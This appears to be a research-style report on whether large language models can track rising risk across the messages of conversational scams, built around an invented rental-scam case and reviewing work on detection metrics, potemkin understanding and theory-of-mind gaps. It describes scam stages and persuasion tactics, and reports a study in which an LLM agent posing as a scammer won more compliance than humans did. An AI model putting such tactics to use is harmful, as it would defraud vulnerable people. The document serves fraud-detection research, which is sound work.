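# Fluency and the tracking of risk over time in large language models: evidence from scam conversations and related tasks

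## Scams that unfold over many messages, and what it takes to follow them

A conversational scam is a fraud carried out over several exchanges with the victim. Romance scams, fake investment schemes and bogus job or rental offers usually work this way. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to distinguish these frauds from one-shot lures, such as a text message about an unpaid road toll. A one-shot lure puts the pretext, the pressure and the link in a single message, so a filter can examine the whole fraud at once. In a conversational scam, the request for money may come weeks after the first message, and much of what precedes it could have come from an honest stranger.

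Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses in the United States at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

Researchers divide these scams into stages in different ways. According to the review *Tainted Love* (2023), the most cited scheme for romance fraud is Whitty's, which has five stages: an ideal profile, grooming, the "sting" (a request for money), sexual abuse and revelation. Not every victim goes through all five. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds and five victims, and divide the scam into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send "wrong number" texts or set up dating profiles, and learn about a target's job, family and investment experience. The Line is weeks or months of friendly daily messages. In the Sinker,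 a senior operator takes over and steers the victim to a fraudulent investment platform, which allows small withdrawals but blocks large ones. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, also describe scammers building trust before committing the fraud. All three accounts can be roughly summarized as contact, trust-building and demand.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one compound division where 87% of the staff worked only on the Hook and the Line, so most of the labour, and presumably most of the text, comes before any demand. Supportive talk of this kind is harmless by itself, and the intent shows only over a longer stretch. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes attackers who raise pressure and commitment step by step instead of asking for sensitive information at the start.

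Large language models (LLMs) can play the scammer well, and they might also be used to warn victims. An LLM is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), usually with further training to follow instructions. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with a human operator and an LLM agent, without telling them that one was a machine. The participants trusted the LLM more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human's. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) adds that scammers can use LLMs to sustain longer conversations and hold back openly malicious requests until the victim trusts them. An LLM that reads along to warn the victim in time must do more than write fluently.

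### A rental offer in six messages

People have reported nearly 65,000 rental scams to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 2020, with a median loss of $1,000, according to the FTC's *Rental scams hit home with $65 million in reported losses* (2025). The case below is invented, but most of the steps in it come from the agency's descriptions.

Lena, a student, answers an advertisement for a one-bedroom apartment. A man calling himself Paul Harris replies that he owns it and that it is still available, and asks when she wants to move and what she does. In his second message, he says he is working abroad until spring and can't show her the apartment, but he sends a lockbox code so she can see it alone. She visits and likes it. In his third, he says she sounds like exactly the tenant he hoped for, and asks for an application with a payslip and a photo of her driver's licence. She sends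 them. In the fourth, he says two other people want the apartment and offers to keep it for her until the next day. She accepts and gives notice on her room. In the fifth, he sends a lease, which she signs. In the sixth, he asks for $1,800 by bank transfer to hold the apartment until the keys arrive by courier.

| Message | Cues in it | What Lena has checked so far | What she has newly conceded | Messages until the demand |
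|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardly any | Nothing | Her plans and occupation | 5 |
| 2 | Owner abroad, no meeting | The apartment exists and the code works | A visit | 4 |
| 3 | Flattery, request for identity documents | No more than before | Payslip and licence | 3 |
| 4 | Urgency, scarcity | No more than before | Her agreement, and her old room | 2 |
| 5 | Official-looking paperwork | No more than before | Her signature | 1 |
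| 6 | Payment before keys | No more than before | Nothing yet | 0 |

A cue is a feature of a single message that often goes with a scam, so a reader can mark cues without knowing what came earlier. The other columns depend on the history. Message 4 has the strongest cue and message 5 has almost none, since landlords do send leases. Yet Lena is worse off after message 5, because she has handed over her documents and signature, given up her old room, and confirmed only that an apartment exists. The tour proves little, because the FTC reports that scammers copy listings from landlords who use self-guided tours and pass on the access code.

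*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) lists what Lena would need to know. It treats a rental as a chain of trust with four links. The contact must have the identity and authority he claims, he must control this particular property, enough independent evidence must support the claims that matter, and the money and documents must go through an authorised channel. One broken link makes the payment unsafe, and Lena hasn't tested any of them.

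In a second version, all six messages are the same word for word, but Lena does some checking after the fifth. The county's property tax records list a Paul Harris as the owner, and she compares his ID with the record on a video call. She then calls the building's management company, using a number from its own website. An employee confirms that Harris is renting out the apartment and reads out the account for deposits, which is the same account named in message 6. These checks remove most of the danger, although the messages still contain every cue.

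The checks work because Harris did not supply them. The FTC recommends tax records for the same purpose, and warns renters to contact an owner or company through details they already have. If Harris had sent a link to the "county records" himself, the conversation would have mentioned verification, but Lena would still have been relying on him. In simulated scams, Yuan and colleagues found that targets often defended themselves by verifying, delaying, or controlling the channel of communication. Lena's phone call both verifies the claim and gives her control of the channel.

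The honest version of Lena's story resembles the legitimate rental conversations that Xu and colleagues wrote, which deliberately include time pressure, remote arrangements, document requests and deposits. A system that adds up the cues in Harris's messages must give both versions of the story the same score.

### Four abilities that can come apart

When we ask whether an LLM "understands" what is happening to Lena, we mean only the understanding that a test can show. We take no position on whether models are conscious, and what fluent answers reveal about understanding is a larger question with its own literature. Even in this narrow sense, there are at least four things to test.

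*Surface fluency* is the ability to produce text that is grammatical, plausible and fitting in style, regardless of the model's other abilities. A model with this ability could write Harris's fifth message, including the cover note. *Cue recognition* is the ability to notice features such as the deadline in message 4, or to name the persuasion technique behind them. Sun and colleagues work with nine such techniques, including authority, liking, and urgency and scarcity. A tester can check cue recognition one message at a time.

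*Risk tracking* means updating an estimate of danger after each turn. In the fraudulent version, the estimate should keep rising through message 5, even though that message seems unremarkable. In the honest version, it should fall after the phone call, so a model that can only become more suspicious is not tracking risk. *Prediction of the next move* means saying, after the lease, that Harris will ask for a deposit next.

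A reader can predict where a scam is heading without tracking how far along it is. Anyone who has read about rental fraud can predict after message 1 that a request for money is coming, and will eventually be right, without knowing whether it is one message away or ten. Fluency is distinct from both skills. A model might write a flawless message 6 and still, as a reader, give the same middling risk score from the first message to the last. Xu and colleagues found that warning the user is also distinct from identifying the broken link. Some of their models warned for the wrong reason, and some named the right problem but recommended no action.

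### Turning a conversation into a score

A turn-by-turn test shows the model a prefix, which is the conversation so far. After message 4, the prefix is Harris's first four messages and any replies from Lena. The finished transcript would be easier to judge because it includes the demand.

Testers then get a risk score in one of two ways. In zero-shot use, they give an LLM instructions but no worked examples or training on the task. They might ask it to return a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the next message is to ask for money. In supervised training, a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, and testers score it on examples it has not seen. The trained systems in this field are often supervised encoders, smaller text models such as BERT that turn a passage into a score and don't hold a conversation.

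The system raises an alarm when a score reaches a chosen threshold. Say it scores five prefixes, and the demand comes next in two of them. It gives those two 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, it raises two alarms, one right and one wrong. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 1/2. Recall, the share of true cases that set off an alarm, is also 1/2. The false positive rate, the share of negative cases that set off an alarm, is 1/3. With the threshold at 0.35, the system catches both true cases and still raises only one false alarm, though lowering the threshold usually adds false alarms.

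AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page from its machine learning course, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The two positives and three negatives in the example form six pairs. The positive scored 0.9 ranks above all three negatives and the one scored 0.4 ranks above two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it, even though no prefix would then come near a threshold of 0.5.

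An AUC is also hard to interpret without knowing which cases count as positive. In a detection test, the positives are scams and the negatives are honest conversations. In a test of progression, the positives can be late moments in a scam and the negatives earlier moments in the same scam. A predictor can score well on this second kind of test without using the text. Suppose one scam makes its demand in the fourth message and another in the fifth. The prefixes end after messages 1, 2 and 3 in the first scam and after messages 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the second, and the last prefix in each is the positive one. If the risk score is just the number of the latest message, nine of the ten pairs of a positive and a negative come out in the right order and one is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is 0.95. Researchers call such a predictor a position-only baseline, and a system that reads the text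 ought to beat it.

Rare positives cause a different problem. Suppose there are 1,000 honest conversations and 10 scams. A system that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, which is why Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, call accuracy misleading on unbalanced data. A system that catches 9 of the 10 scams with a false positive rate of 5% also raises 50 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 9 in 59, or about 15%. AUC can hide this too, since it depends on the false positive rate. Liu and colleagues recommend also looking at the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which falls when false alarms far outnumber true ones.

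None of these measures shows how early a warning comes. Sun and colleagues measure this with alert time, which is how many turns before the critical event a system first raises an alarm. They set the threshold so that every system has the same false positive rate. If the first alarm in Lena's case comes at message 4, the alert time is two.

### The claim, and two ways to read it

This report examines Sun and colleagues' conclusion that current models pick up some of the cues of a scam but struggle to track how the risk escalates and how the manipulation unfolds from turn to turn. The most striking evidence for it is that the LLMs they tested zero-shot ranked prefixes less well than a baseline that used only position.

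One reading is that the models lack the ability to follow a scam as it unfolds. They have seen enough descriptions of scams to recognise a false deadline and write a convincing landlord, but they don't track what the victim has verified and given away. The other reading is that the models have the ability, at least in part, but the tests fail to elicit or measure it. A zero-shot model isn't told exactly what "approaching" the end means, and it must reduce its judgement to one number. The trained systems have seen thousands of labelled cases, and even the position-only baseline has learned at which round conversations in that collection tend to end. A zero-shot model may lose to that baseline more because it lacks this information than because it misses the danger. Still, a good tracker should find something in the text to make up for the missing information, so the result is some evidence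 for the first reading.

When Xu and colleagues tested five LLMs on the same rental scams, the share of scams in which the model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%, so the claim that LLMs can't track risk is probably too broad to be true. The format of the test also clearly affects the results. Showing the finished transcript all at once, instead of message by message, made GPT-4o better at naming the broken link and Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse.

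The two readings predict different results. If the gap closes once an LLM gets the same labelled examples as the encoder, or just a clearer question, then most of the gap came from how the test was set up. If the gap remains, and the model still warns of a scam after Lena's call to the management company, the case that the model lacks an ability becomes much stronger.

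## Fluent answers as evidence of understanding

When someone explains clearly how rental fraud works, listeners tend to assume that this person would also notice it happening. That assumption is usually safe with people but less clearly safe with LLMs, even though they can now pass for human in conversation. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of LLMs as stand-ins for people in social simulations. It cites a Turing test in which judges had to say which of two conversation partners was the human. The judges picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of cases and Llama-3.1 in 56%, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell. Taillandier and colleagues accept this as evidence of stylistic skill, but they deny that believable dialogue makes a model a valid account of how people decide. They warn that a simulation built on that assumption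 may fail once conditions change.

### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. A model trained to predict text is given only form, so they conclude that its training data cannot teach it this relation. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, connects this concern to Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem of 1990, which asks how symbols explained only by other symbols could refer to anything.

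Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen land, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well, because many different replies would be acceptable. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, a vague compliment may still be convincing. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, since it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

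Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to each other, rather than in links to objects. This is plausible for many of the words that matter in a scam. Most of what there is to know about a "deposit" is how it relates to leases, landlords, payments and refunds, and text often describes those relations. A separate reply is that most current LLMs don't learn from form alone, because developers also train them on human ratings of their answers, on the results of running code and often on images. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, but it means the argument applies to fewer real systems.

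Current LLMs do give usable advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could answer that these models have read thousands of accounts of bear attacks, while the octopus had read only the chatter of two people. That seems right, so a good answer to a familiar question doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. Lena's safety doesn't depend much on that dispute, though. If a system has learned enough relations from text to warn her in time, she is safe whether or not it grasps what Harris intends. Bender and Koller's argument is more useful for suggesting where to look for failures, namely in situations where the usual reply is wrong.

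### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues (2024) draw a distinction that is easier to test, between formal and functional linguistic competence. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) summarise it in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Formal competence is the ability to use valid words, in their proper sense, with correct syntax. Functional competence is the ability to get something done with language. Mahowald and colleagues divide it into formal reasoning, world knowledge, social reasoning and situation modelling, which includes keeping track of the state of a conversation. They argue that the human brain handles formal competence in a dedicated language network and functional competence elsewhere, and that LLMs are strong on formal competence and patchy on functional competence.

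In these terms, surface fluency is close to formal competence, while risk tracking is a functional ability. Writing Harris's cover note for the lease mostly requires formal competence, but noticing that Lena has signed a lease without ever confirming who owns the apartment requires situation modelling.

Critics object to the distinction on two grounds. Hanna and colleagues report that some neuroscientists question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all, while others think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on brain imaging. The second objection is that LLMs have become much better at reasoning, mostly through training after the initial text prediction. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge this improvement but still see a clear difference in how easily models acquire the two competences. "Functional competence" also covers many different abilities.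 A model may have become good at mathematics without becoming any better at following a conversation, so success or failure in one area is weak evidence about the others.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether the two competences use separate mechanisms inside models. They looked for the circuits behind five formal and five functional tasks in five LLMs. A circuit is the smallest part of a model's network that is enough to perform a task. To check a candidate circuit, they gave the model an input such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb, and replaced the activity everywhere outside the circuit with activity from a contrasting input, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are", the circuit was enough to perform the task.

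The result depends on how one compares the circuits. Circuits for formal tasks shared few components with circuits for functional tasks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the formal circuits also shared few components with each other, so the models have no single language module of the kind proposed for the brain. Hanna and colleagues then used the circuit for one task to perform another. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks. This is some evidence that the models separate the two kinds of ability, but it doesn't explain why functional abilities lag. Hanna and colleagues point out that if models already have this separation and still do poorly on functional tasks, separation isn't enough to fix the problem.

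Saldaña Ulloa tried to test whether comprehension and production can fail separately in small models. He measured comprehension by whether a model gives the right word a higher probability than a wrong one, and production by whether the right word is the model's top choice. But a word that is more probable than every other word in the vocabulary is also more probable than the one wrong word, so under these definitions no model could produce correctly while failing to comprehend. He withdrew the test. To find a gap between two abilities from a model's behavior, researchers need tasks that a model could in principle pass or fail independently.

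### Potemkin understanding

Explaining a concept and using it are two such tasks. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with the question of why exams work for people. An exam covers only a tiny part of what one could ask about a concept, but it works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

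In the formal version, X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns each string in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F<sub>l</sub> is the corresponding set for LLMs. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any f in F<sub>h</sub> that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore has the correct interpretation.

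Take scarcity pressure, the technique in Harris's fourth message, and suppose that people hold only the first two interpretations in this invented example:

| Does this sentence apply scarcity pressure? | "Two other people want the apartment" | "The lease runs for twelve months" | "This is the last one at this price" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human mistake: any limit counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
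| Mistake that no person makes | Yes | No | No |

The sentence about the lease is a keystone, because a person who answers "no" must hold the correct interpretation. A model with the interpretation in the bottom row also answers "no", but then gets the last sentence wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. In their terms, f agrees with f\* on the keystones but differs from it on at least one other string. Each such string is a "potemkin".

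An exam can therefore be valid for people and invalid for a model. Mancoridis and colleagues give F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub> as the condition under which keystones also work for LLMs. Strictly, F<sub>l</sub> only needs to be a subset of F<sub>h</sub>, since keystones would still work for a model that makes only some of the human mistakes. Giving the model more exams written for people cannot establish either condition.

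In their main experiment, the keystone for each concept was its definition. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.3, Qwen2-VL, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct. They then asked the models to apply the same concepts by classifying examples, generating an example under constraints, and editing a text so that it would or wouldn't be an example. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

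The potemkin rate measures errors only on concepts that the model had defined correctly. Averaged over the models, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but these rates are not on the same scale. Guessing would get 50% of the classification answers wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make a score of 1 mean chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the classification answers were wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40% of the generated and edited texts were wrong, a larger share than for classification despite the lower potemkin rate.

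A second experiment tested whether the models had a mistaken but consistent idea of each concept. Each model produced an example or a non-example, then judged in a separate query whether its own text was an example. On the doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself in almost a third of cases. Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored much lower: OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04.

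Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test. When a model answered a standard benchmark question correctly, they had it write and answer five related questions, then grade its answers. They also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers. The overall score, which is twice the rate at which the models' grades differed from the expected ones, was 0.62. The researchers call this a lower bound because it doesn't count cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. The score is hard to interpret, though. A grader that approved everything would score 1, so the 0.82 for Llama-3.3 and 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash may partly reflect lenient grading. In addition, o3-mini scored 0.66 despite being almost perfectly consistent in the other test.

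### Objections and newer tests

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply them. It also complains that the experiment has no human baseline, that the examples of psychological bias come from 40 posts on a Reddit forum, and that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. The last complaint has some merit, but the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which understates those errors by half.

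The missing baseline is the most serious of these objections. The paper claims that no human would give the models' combinations of right and wrong answers, but it supports this with examples that look obvious to a reader. The definition is also very strict, because it counts any departure from f\* as a misunderstanding. A poet who miscounts a syllable once would have potemkin understanding of the haiku. Even so, the models failed 40% of the time when generating examples of concepts they had just defined, which is hard to put down to slips, and the LessWrong post agrees that people would probably do better.

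The general point about exams doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, notes that test items may relate to each other and to the underlying trait differently in LLMs than in people. An LLM will always get a score, but if the items do relate differently, that score predicts less about its other behaviour. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches a similar view using validity theory, the study of what one may infer from test scores. It adds that researchers don't know whether LLM "cognition" is comparable to human cognition, so it is risky to interpret an LLM's score on a human test as one would a person's.

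The seven models are now old, and newer work on related gaps has mixed results. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tests models in markets where competing sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases, but turned that knowledge into the correct action only once in 135 judgements. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one of five prompting conditions, it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in 25.9% of cases, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. Equal rates don't show this, because the correct descriptions and the correct actions can occur in different cases. The paper's table still lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition, which appears to be the share of cases in which a correct description came with a wrong action. If so, more than half of the correct descriptions were not followed by the correct action. The sample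 is also small, with apparently 27 cases per condition.

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models with a cleaner design. They used Korean exam questions to write new ones that need the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. In the easier type, the model must decide whether a case meets the condition of a single rule. In the harder type, it must decide which of two or more competing rules governs. For 30 source questions, they had new questions of both types. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on each type, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% on the easier type to 81.7% on the harder one, and the Korean model A.X K1 fell from 51.7% to 21.7%.

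Supplying the relevant facts removed most errors on the easier type but left more on the harder one. Adding statements about how the facts relate, such as which is the rule and which the exception, raised all eight models' scores on the harder type by between 2.9 and 15.3 points. So some of the errors came from failing to apply knowledge rather than lacking it. However, there were only thirty source questions, and Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, had answered wrongly, which may favour some models over others. The results suggest that the gap between knowing facts and applying them is no longer universal among leading models but persists in some.

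The harder type resembles the honest version of Lena's story. The deadline and the advance payment suggest a scam, but her call to the management company suggests otherwise, and a reader has to see that the call matters more.

### Recognising a belief and using it

A scam depends on what the victim doesn't know, so an LLM needs some *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, to follow one. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes recognising a mental state from using it to predict or judge behaviour. Its clearest examples come from SimpleToM, a benchmark of 1,147 very short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that contains mouldy chips in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can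 or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about awareness correctly, but only 27.5% of the other two kinds taken together. Saxena and colleagues compared three models on three benchmarks that allow such a split:

| Benchmark | Model | Recognising (%) | Applying (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 27.5 | 71.9 |
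| SimpleToM | GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| SimpleToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| OpenToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1 | 40.9 | 5.2 |
| OpenToM | GPT-oss-20B | 35.1 | 35.9 | −0.8 |
| OpenToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.5 | 38.0 | 8.5 |
| DynToM | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| DynToM | GPT-oss-20B | 16.6 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| DynToM | Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5 | 37.8 | −7.3 |

The gaps outside SimpleToM are much smaller, and for Qwen on DynToM the order is clearly reversed. This isn't especially encouraging, because the models' recognition scores are also low there. On DynToM, guessing would yield about 14%. The comparison is also looser on these benchmarks, because SimpleToM is the only one whose questions about each story all concern the same fact. OpenToM, for instance, compares questions about a character's attitude to an event with questions about what the character can infer about an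 object, and one kind may be harder than the other.

The low SimpleToM scores are worse than guessing would produce. The questions have two options, so guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-oss-20B got 3.1% of the judgement questions right, so it almost always said the unaware character had acted unreasonably. It seems to have answered from what the reader knows rather than what Mary knows, although it had just stated correctly that Mary didn't know. The model may also have taken "reasonable" to mean "a good idea, all things considered", in which case the wording explains part of the failure. But Llama also scored well below chance, at 28.9%, when predicting what the character would do next, and that question doesn't have this ambiguity.

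Saxena and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They considered two hypotheses, which closely match the two readings of the scam results. The models either lack the ability to apply what they recognise, or have it but don't use it under standard conditions. The most informative intervention was to remind the model of its own answer about Mary's awareness before asking the next question. This added no information that the model hadn't produced itself, yet it raised Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. A small update of the model's weights on a worked example brought it to 69.7%. SimpleToM had reported an increase from 49.5% to 82.8% with the same kind of reminder for GPT-4o, an older but much larger model.

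Other results fit the first hypothesis better, or at least don't fit the second. The reminder raised Llama's score on the judgement questions only from 26.2% to 34.0%. Showing Llama a worked example instead raised its behaviour prediction score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%, so the example may have taught it which kind of answer to give rather than how to reason about Mary. DynToM follows characters through five successive scenes and asks how their beliefs and feelings change. Even a table in the prompt giving the correct mental state for every scene didn't help much. With it, Qwen's overall accuracy reached 42.2%, Llama's 22.0% and GPT-oss's 14.5%. DynToM is the closest of these benchmarks to following a scam, and help improved results least there. All three models are small, though, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger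 ones behave the same way.

### Judging items and listing them

On a simple task, reasoning before answering can almost entirely close the gap between how well a model judges items and how well it lists them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, showed models a list of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one condition, the model judged each word separately. In the other, it had to list all the words that fit the rule. The task requires no specialist knowledge, and the words are in the prompt. They scored both conditions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The largest open model they tested in this way, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing.

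Two controls help show where the models fail. Chen and colleagues replaced the free list with a form in which the model ticks each word or leaves it unticked, so that it no longer has to copy words or decide when to stop. This raised the scores of three smaller Qwen models by between 0.02 and 0.13, but most of the gap remained. The same three models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when asked to write the rule as a line of code instead. They could state the rule almost perfectly and judge single words fairly well, but they couldn't reliably write out the whole set at once.

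These tests ran without reasoning. In that setting, GPT-5.1 scored 0.932 for judging and 0.673 for listing, a gap of 0.259. With reasoning on, even at low effort, it scored 0.984 and 0.976, and the remaining gap of 0.008 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning shrank the gap from 0.080 to 0.035. Reasoning probably helps because the model can judge each word before it writes the list, and it is better at judging than listing.

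Reasoning was a less reliable remedy where the model had no simple rule to apply. Chen and colleagues also had models write test suites, sets of checks that a computer program must pass, from a description of what the program should do. Without reasoning, models often wrote suites that rejected correct programs, usually because they had miscalculated the correct output. With reasoning, Opus 4.8's gap between judging programs and writing suites fell from 0.274 to 0.096. GPT-5.1's rose from 0.309 to 0.441, though the uncertainty is large enough that the increase may not be real.

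Spotting cues in a scam is closer to the word task, since a model can check each message against a list of known techniques. Working out what Lena has left unverified is more like writing the test suite, because it requires noticing what is absent from the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing a list were also much better at catching an item that didn't belong than at noticing a missing one.

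### What follows for the scam results

These experiments make it hard to infer one ability from another. A model that defines scarcity pressure or names it in Harris's fourth message may still fail to use that knowledge when estimating how much danger Lena is in, so a test has to measure risk estimation directly. The inference also fails in the other direction, since Qwen did better on DynToM's questions about change than on its questions about single scenes.

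These results are much weaker evidence that the models lack the ability. Llama's predictions about Mary more than doubled in accuracy once it was shown its own previous answer, and GPT-5.1 needed only some reasoning before it answered. A poor zero-shot score on scam progression could have a similarly simple cause. But the improvements were uneven, and smallest on DynToM, where the model had to follow changes over time. Formal results on state tracking give some reason to expect this, at least for models that answer without intermediate steps.

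The value of an ability that appears only with a reminder also depends on who gives the reminder. A researcher who wants to know what LLMs can do learns more from the score with a reminder. Lena, however, depends on how the system she uses performs. If its designers left out the reminder, the system may detect that she doesn't know who owns the apartment and still answer that the lease looks fine.

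## Recognising scams in single messages and finished transcripts

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that current models pick up some of the cues of a scam. The simplest way to check this is to remove the need for tracking, by giving the model a single message or a finished conversation to classify as a scam or not. LLMs catch most scams in these tests, but many models are much worse at recognising honest messages as honest. Some of the highest scores also come from tests that a system can pass without following what happened.

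### Catching scams and clearing honest messages

*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs on 2,742 real text messages. The messages came from a Reddit forum about scams, image searches for phrases such as "fake delivery SMS", and screenshots that paid online workers submitted. Annotators labelled 1,295 as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain, meaning that even an expert could not decide without further information, such as the sender's address. The table shows the share of each group that a model labelled correctly when it had only a short instruction. The bottom row is for a system that always answers "scam".

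| Model | All texts (%) | Scam (%) | Clean (%) | Uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o1 (presumably OpenAI's o1) | 64.1 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 22.9 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 61.6 | 87.8 | 32.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0 | 91.9 | 42.6 | 25.9 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 57.3 | 82.9 | 11.0 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2 | 98.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Always "scam" | 47.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

o1 scored only 64% overall, but it missed fewer than 8% of the scams. Almost two thirds of its errors were on the uncertain texts, which it usually labelled "scam" or "clean". Llama 3 8B missed even fewer scams, but only because it labelled nearly everything a scam.

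Results also varied by type of scam. Among the scams that annotators had labelled by type, o1 caught 120 of 121 package delivery scams and 83 of 84 fake invoices, but only 67 of 92 fake online shops. Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that the shops were harder because much of the evidence lay behind links. o1 also caught 17 of 19 romance scams, but 19 cases are too few to show much about how well it detects the kind of fraud that depends most on a long conversation.

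Changing the prompt had large and inconsistent effects, so one zero-shot score is weak evidence of what a model can do. Adding a list of twelve common signs of a scam raised the share of clean texts that Llama 3.1 8B recognised from 2.6% to 41.9%, while the share of scams it caught fell only from 95.8% to 91.8%. Perhaps the list helped the model classify a text as clean when none of the signs were present. The same list slightly lowered o1's overall score. When the prompt included a safety check of the links, the share of scams that ChatGPT 4 Turbo caught fell from 82.9% to 10.5%.

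Training a smaller model didn't solve the problem either. A BERT classifier trained on 1,200 of the texts got 59% right on a balanced test set. On 59,991 texts from a security company, it got 39.3% right, compared with 59.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 51.8% for always answering "scam".

All nine LLMs date from 2023 and 2024. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, tested four models, including GPT-5, on 175,430 message scams that Reddit users had reported. The models did well on toll and postal scams, which follow fixed templates, and had more trouble with romance and "wrong number" scams. The highest miss rate was 18.8%. The highest false positive rate, 60.2%, came from a version of Mistral that its developers had fine-tuned to detect fraud.

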